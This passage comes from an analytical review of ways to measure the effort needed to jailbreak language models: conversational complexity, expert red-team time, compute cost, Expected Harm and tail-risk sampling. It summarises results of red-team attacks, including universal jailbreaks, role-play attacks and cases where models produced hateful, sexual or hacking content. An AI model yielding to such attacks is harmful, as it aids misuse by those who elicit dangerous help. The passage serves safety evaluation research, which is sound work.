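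A small number of harmful conversations is itself a sign of safety, but the ordinary attack success rate already measures this. The rejection sampling models faced almost 4,000 attempts, not many fewer than the plain models, and failed on just 22. By this count, harmful conversations make up 27% of attempts on plain models, 28% for context distillation, 2% for RLHF and 0.6% for rejection sampling. Showing that MCC adds something would require repeatedly drawing equal numbers of harmful conversations from each type of model and comparing the average minimums. Burden and colleagues have published their results for individual conversations, so anyone could do this.

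The plain models have a lower MCC than the models with context distillation, and sample size does not explain this, because the context distillation sample is larger. Here the MCC disagrees with the success rate. The two types failed about equally often, and Ganguli and colleagues found neither significantly harder to attack, but the gap of 8.8 bits gives the simplest conversation with a plain model more than 400 times the weight of the simplest one with a context-distilled model. This could be a real difference that the success rate misses, or it could result from one crowdworker's choice of words.

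The minimums also come from different kinds of harm. The plain model replied to a sexual request, the context distillation model expressed hatred of a group, the RLHF model recommended pornographic websites, and the rejection sampling model gave advice about storing a body part. MCC is defined by the easiest way to get a particular output, so these four numbers measure different things. The body-part question may need more bits just because people rarely ask it. A fairer test would give all four models the same simple requests.

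None of the four replies comes close to instructions for a weapon, though their harmlessness scores are all near −2. The model that assigns these scores also helped build the two safest model types. RLHF trained models to score well on it, and rejection sampling used it to choose replies, so both were bound to get good scores. In informal tests at Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues also found attacks on the RLHF model, including role-play requests, that are not in the released data. Some of these could be simpler than anything in the table.

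The simplest conversation does not always dominate the risk score, contrary to what Burden and colleagues argue. It accounts for most of the total for three of the types, but only 23% for context distillation, which has by far the largest number of harmful conversations. Its share could be even lower across all possible conversations, which the score is supposed to cover.

### Two million conversations from everyday use

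In a later study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) found hardly any difference in complexity between jailbreaks and normal use. They collected about 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets and analysed 103,981 of them. Most of the collection came from general chatbot users, and some from hacking events and a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations. The 12 measures included length, vocabulary, readability, compressibility and predictability under a small language model.

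They compared groups using Cliff's delta. For length, this is the probability that a random jailbreak message is longer than a random normal one, minus the probability that it is shorter. Zero means that neither group tends to be longer. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016, and the largest value was 0.20, for length in words. A delta of 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60, close to the 0.622 that Burden and colleagues got for RLHF models. The two studies may therefore disagree less about models with safety training than their conclusions suggest.

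Part of the remaining difference could come from the labels. Creo and colleagues used automatic toxicity ratings and counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the assistant's messages were toxic. An exchange of insults meets this definition, but a polite request that gets dangerous instructions in neutral prose may not, and would then count as normal use. If many of the most worrying cases are in the normal group, comparing the two groups will not show how complex those cases are.

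The studies also used different comparison groups. In Anthropic's data, everyone was trying to cause harm, so Burden and colleagues compared attacks that worked with attacks that failed. Creo and colleagues compared jailbreaks with all other chatbot use, which includes pasting in long documents and computer code. A successful attack can be more elaborate than a failed one and still be simpler than a request to fix a program.

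Creo and colleagues also measured individual messages, while CC adds up the whole conversation. If an attacker sends ten messages of 40 bits each, the conversation has a CC of 400 bits, but each message is as simple as a normal user's single 40-bit question. Harmful conversations could therefore have a higher total without containing any complicated messages. This would fit both studies and mean that the extra effort in 2024 consisted mostly of sending more messages.

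The studies also differ on power laws. Under a power law, the frequency of a value x is proportional to x^−α, so very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Burden and colleagues estimated α at 13.8 for the length of harmless conversations and 5.2 for harmful ones. At these values, doubling the length makes harmless conversations about 14,000 times rarer and harmful ones about 37 times rarer. They concede that their data cover too narrow a range to establish a power law, but suggest that human conversations with language models have no typical scale.

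Creo and colleagues tested 36 combinations of measure and conversation type and found no power law in any of them. They compared the power law with two other distributions, the exponential and the lognormal, and accepted it only if neither comparison showed a clearly better fit. A power law that fitted clearly better than both would therefore have failed too, so their result is weaker evidence against the earlier claim than 36 failures out of 36 would suggest.

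They also argue that the complexity of human jailbreaks has a natural ceiling, partly because it does not follow a power law. But exponential and lognormal distributions have no maximum either. Their better evidence is that the complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time in one large dataset, while the toxicity of the chatbot's replies fell in June 2023. This suggests that most users did not respond to better safeguards with more elaborate prompts. It does not show how simple the easiest successful prompt was before or after that drop.

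### Measurements on current models

No one appears to have published an MCC for a current model. Pass has since defined the value of a prompt by how many bits it saves in describing the desired output, but this measures the prompt's contribution rather than how hard it is to think of.

The closest thing to suitable data is a test that reuses Anthropic's conversations. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a page from a Stanford group, lists results for 81 models on the same 995 prompts, including each response. One could use a reference model to measure each prompt's complexity, then find the simplest prompt on which each model fails. Every model would get the same requests and the same number of attempts, unlike in the 2024 comparison. But AIMS marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models, and a model that refuses all 995 prompts would get no estimate. For such models,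 someone would have to search for new prompts, starting with the simplest.

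## Other ways to measure the effort of eliciting harm

### Expert time

One can also measure effort by timing people as they try to break a model, instead of counting bits. In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. In both tests, which concerned biological misuse, the institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The first system took them 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort, and they had to develop a new attack.

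The 40-fold difference may not reflect progress over six months, because the institute doesn't name the systems and also found large differences between recent models. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, a 30-fold difference (*State of Jailbreaks*, 2025). Davies also estimates that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

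The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, much longer than the earlier 10 minutes for harms outside biology. Developers may have extended their strongest safeguards to hacking, though one result on one model is weak evidence.

Effort can also be measured in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, though a better attacker might find a cheaper one. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*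 mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

A recorded time is an upper bound on the least time a team of that skill needs, just as a measured MCC is an upper bound on the true minimum. But the time includes failed attempts, whereas CC covers only the conversation that worked. Publishing a working prompt also reduces the time needed, but doesn't change the prompt's CC under a fixed reference model.

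Expert time also has limits as a measure. A universal jailbreak only has to be found once, so seven hours of work spread over 1,000 harmful requests comes to about 25 seconds each. Expert time also doesn't show how easily an ordinary user might get a harmful answer. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but it also found that some systems answer certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Those cases would show up as a low MCC.

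### Computing cost

Automated attacks take little human time but a lot of computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure that computation in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations. They borrow the idea from cryptography, where a system's work factor is the computation needed to break it. If an attack succeeds against one model on the first attempt and against another on the tenth, its success rate after ten attempts is 100% for both, but the second took ten times as many queries.

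Their main measure is the cost at which half of the harmful requests in a test set succeed:

$$C_{@0.5}(M,\pi) = \min_{\lambda}\{\bar{C}(M,\pi,\lambda) : \hat{R}(M,\pi,\lambda) \ge 0.5\}$$

Here π is the attack method and λ is the number of queries allowed per request. R̂ is the share of requests that succeed within that limit, and C̄ is the average computation spent per request. The "min" picks the smallest sufficient query limit, but the measure is still an average over requests, so a model with one glaring weakness can still score well. In one case the measure is infinite because only 31% of requests succeeded within ten queries, short of the required 50%.

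Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten small open-weight models with three kinds of attack. In one model family, the least compute needed to break the model rose from 9 to 52 TFLOPs after the first stage of training on example answers, then fell by half to 26 by the final stage.

The computation needed to elicit harm also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm within a single model that had gone through special safety training, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. The overall average rose only slightly with this training, from 21 to 25 TFLOPs, and for cybercrime an attacker got more harmful output per unit of computation than from the version without it. Reporting MCC by kind of harm would also reveal such gaps.

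The comparison between model sizes is less convincing. Under the most computation-heavy attack, breaking a model with about 15 times as many parameters took 20 times as much computation. But a larger model needs more computation for every reply, so most of that increase would have appeared even if both models had been broken after the same number of attempts. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot also doesn't pay for this computation directly.

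The absolute figures are also hard to interpret. They are supposed to include the compute used by a judge model to check whether each attempt succeeded. By the paper's formula, a single check of about 2,000 tokens takes roughly 32 TFLOPs, but two of the reported totals are below 10 TFLOPs.

Measuring computation accounts for running time, which Kolmogorov complexity leaves out by definition. Suppose a short program searches for hours and finds a string of gibberish that breaks a model. Given access to that model, the string has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the short program outputs it. But LLaMA-2 would assign it many bits, because no one would normally type it. Neither number measures how long the search took. Levin proposed a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. This variant would put the attacker's ingenuity and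 computation on one scale, where a search of 500 TFLOPs would add about 49 bits.

### The cost of acting on the answer

A harmful answer does no physical damage until someone acts on it. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, therefore look at the obstacles that remain after the model has replied:

$$\text{Expected Harm} = \text{Severity} \times \Pr(\text{Execution} \mid \text{Model response})$$

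A language model rates the harm's severity from 1 to 5. It also rates the difficulty of carrying out the harm, based on expertise, equipment, time and legality, and people check a sample of the difficulty ratings. The likelihood that someone carries out the harm is assumed to fall as the difficulty rises, rather than estimated from what people do. This is similar to the assumption that a message's probability falls with its complexity.

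In two large collections of real chatbot conversations, harmful requests had average cost scores of only 1.35 and 1.13. The average across four standard safety tests was about 1.5 times as high, so the tests put too much weight on harms that few people could carry out. Chen and colleagues also found that models refuse high-cost harms more reliably than low-cost ones. For one of OpenAI's open-weight models, requests of medium severity succeeded 34% of the time at the lowest cost level and never at the highest.

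They regard this as a dangerous mismatch, because the easiest harms are the most likely to happen. This is only partly convincing, since a person may be able to do a harm that takes no special knowledge just as well without the chatbot. The formula counts the full likelihood that the harm is carried out after a reply, but the model should be judged by how much the reply increased that likelihood.

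Expected Harm accounts for how hard harmful instructions are to carry out, while CC measures how hard they are to elicit, so a model can be weak on one and strong on the other. Suppose a 30-bit conversation produces instructions that one recipient in 1,000 could follow, and a 33-bit conversation produces equally severe instructions that one in ten could follow. The universal risk function gives the first eight times the weight of the second, but once the likelihood of execution is included, the second contributes 12.5 times as much risk as the first. The paper's framework could include this correction by replacing the harm score with expected harm.

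### Bounds on the chance of a catastrophic reply

Wang and colleagues bound the probability of a catastrophic reply with C3LLM, a method that requires a stated distribution of conversations. They collected 100 related questions for each of 68 dangerous goals involving chemistry, biology or cybercrime, and defined four rules for drawing a sequence of these questions. For each goal and rule, they drew 50 sequences, put them to a model and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply was catastrophic.

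The result is a 95% confidence interval for the probability of at least one such reply. For cybercrime under one rule, the median interval across goals was 72% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4. Under two of the other rules, Claude's interval was 20% to 47%. Since the interval for the same model changed with the rule, a bound means little without the distribution it is based on.

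Fifty conversations are enough to expose a bad model but not to certify a good one. If none of the 50 goes wrong, the upper limit is the failure probability p at which 50 clean conversations in a row would still have a 2.5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.071$$

Even with no failures observed, the true failure rate could therefore be as high as 7%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations without a failure.

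Because C3LLM works with probabilities, it includes the chance that the model refuses, which the definition of MCC ignores. But it draws questions uniformly at each step, so a question only a specialist would think of is as likely as one anybody might ask. A reference model playing the user could weight the questions more realistically, and C3LLM would then estimate much the same quantity as the universal risk function. Plain sampling would be impractical in that case, because the simplest harmful conversation that Burden and colleagues found has a complexity of 43.7 bits, which means LLaMA-2 would produce the user's side of it about once in 14 trillion attempts.

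### The probability of a rare reply

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies rare events. It fixes the user's message and estimates the probability that the model's reply is harmful. This probability, P(o | C, U, M), appears in the full risk sum but not in the universal risk function.

Trying each message once gives a poor estimate of the probability that it will get a harmful reply. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

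Sampling on that scale takes a lot of computation, so they use importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each of those 50 is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Each then counts as 0.001 of a harmful reply, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 replies from the original model would most likely produce no harmful ones. In their tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

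Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. The researchers had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to get around safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply went from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. This increase, a factor of about 200,000, changes the risk score as much as a difference of 18 bits of complexity would. Two paraphrases can differ this much in risk even if they are equally easy to think of.

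The two approaches fit together well. For conversations with a single user message u, and with harm counted as 0 or 1, one can write

$$\operatorname{Risk}(M) \approx \sum_u 2^{-CC(u)}\, Q(u)$$

where Q(u) is the probability of a harmful reply. A 40-bit message that works once in 10,000 tries then counts as much as a 53-bit message that always works. This version also stops the score from counting a message's full weight again for each different harmful reply. For longer conversations, Angell and colleagues propose adding a simulated user who reacts to the replies. The reference model in CC could play that part.

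The method has so far been tested only with single messages on small open models, and it needs access to a model's parameters. Developers could apply it to their own closed models, but outside researchers usually could not.

### Scoring conversations that have already happened

| Measure | What counts as effort | Type of figure | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time | Hours of skilled work | Time to the first success | Experts and access to the model |
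| Computing cost | Arithmetic operations | Average cost at 50% success | Automated attacks on the model |
| Expected Harm | Obstacles after the reply | Severity times assumed likelihood | Ratings of cost and severity |
| C3LLM | None | Bounds on a probability | A distribution of conversations and access to the model |
| Rare-reply estimation | None | Probability for one message | The model's parameters |
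| CC | Information in the user's messages | Total per conversation, or the minimum found | A transcript and a reference model |

An evaluator can compute CC from an existing transcript without running a new attack, so it can be applied to a model that no longer exists, as with Sydney, or to one that a company doesn't let outsiders access. Scoring also takes little compute. By the usual approximation of two operations per parameter per token, scoring a 1,000-token transcript with LLaMA-2 7B takes about 14 trillion operations. This gives a separate score for each message.

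*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes another transcript measure, a score for conversations that become unsafe through a series of individually acceptable messages. Its main test pairs unsafe conversations with harmless ones that also have eight user turns, so the number of turns cannot explain the difference. The 2024 comparison of harmful and harmless conversations did not match them by number of turns.

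The larger gap is that none of these studies checks CC against the time or skill people need to elicit harm. Burden and colleagues assume that shorter conversations and simpler messages take users less effort, which they call reasonable for the average user. This assumption could fail for the institute's two jailbreaks, because the publicly known attack that took 10 minutes might well have involved a longer conversation and more complex messages than the new one that took seven hours.

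Researchers could test CC directly, without dangerous material, by asking novices and experts to get a chatbot to reveal a harmless secret that it has instructions to keep. They could record how long each person takes, including failed attempts, then calculate the CC of each successful conversation and see whether it predicts the time better than length does. The comparison with length matters because the two measures agreed closely on Anthropic's data.

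Such a test would also show how to convert bits into effort. If people only had to type a message they already had in mind, the time would grow roughly in proportion to its length. If they had to guess at random, each extra bit would double the time, so a 40-fold increase in time would correspond to only about five bits. The risk score halves a conversation's weight with every bit, which fits guessing much better than typing. Real attackers reason, copy and learn from refusals, so the true relationship could differ considerably from both.
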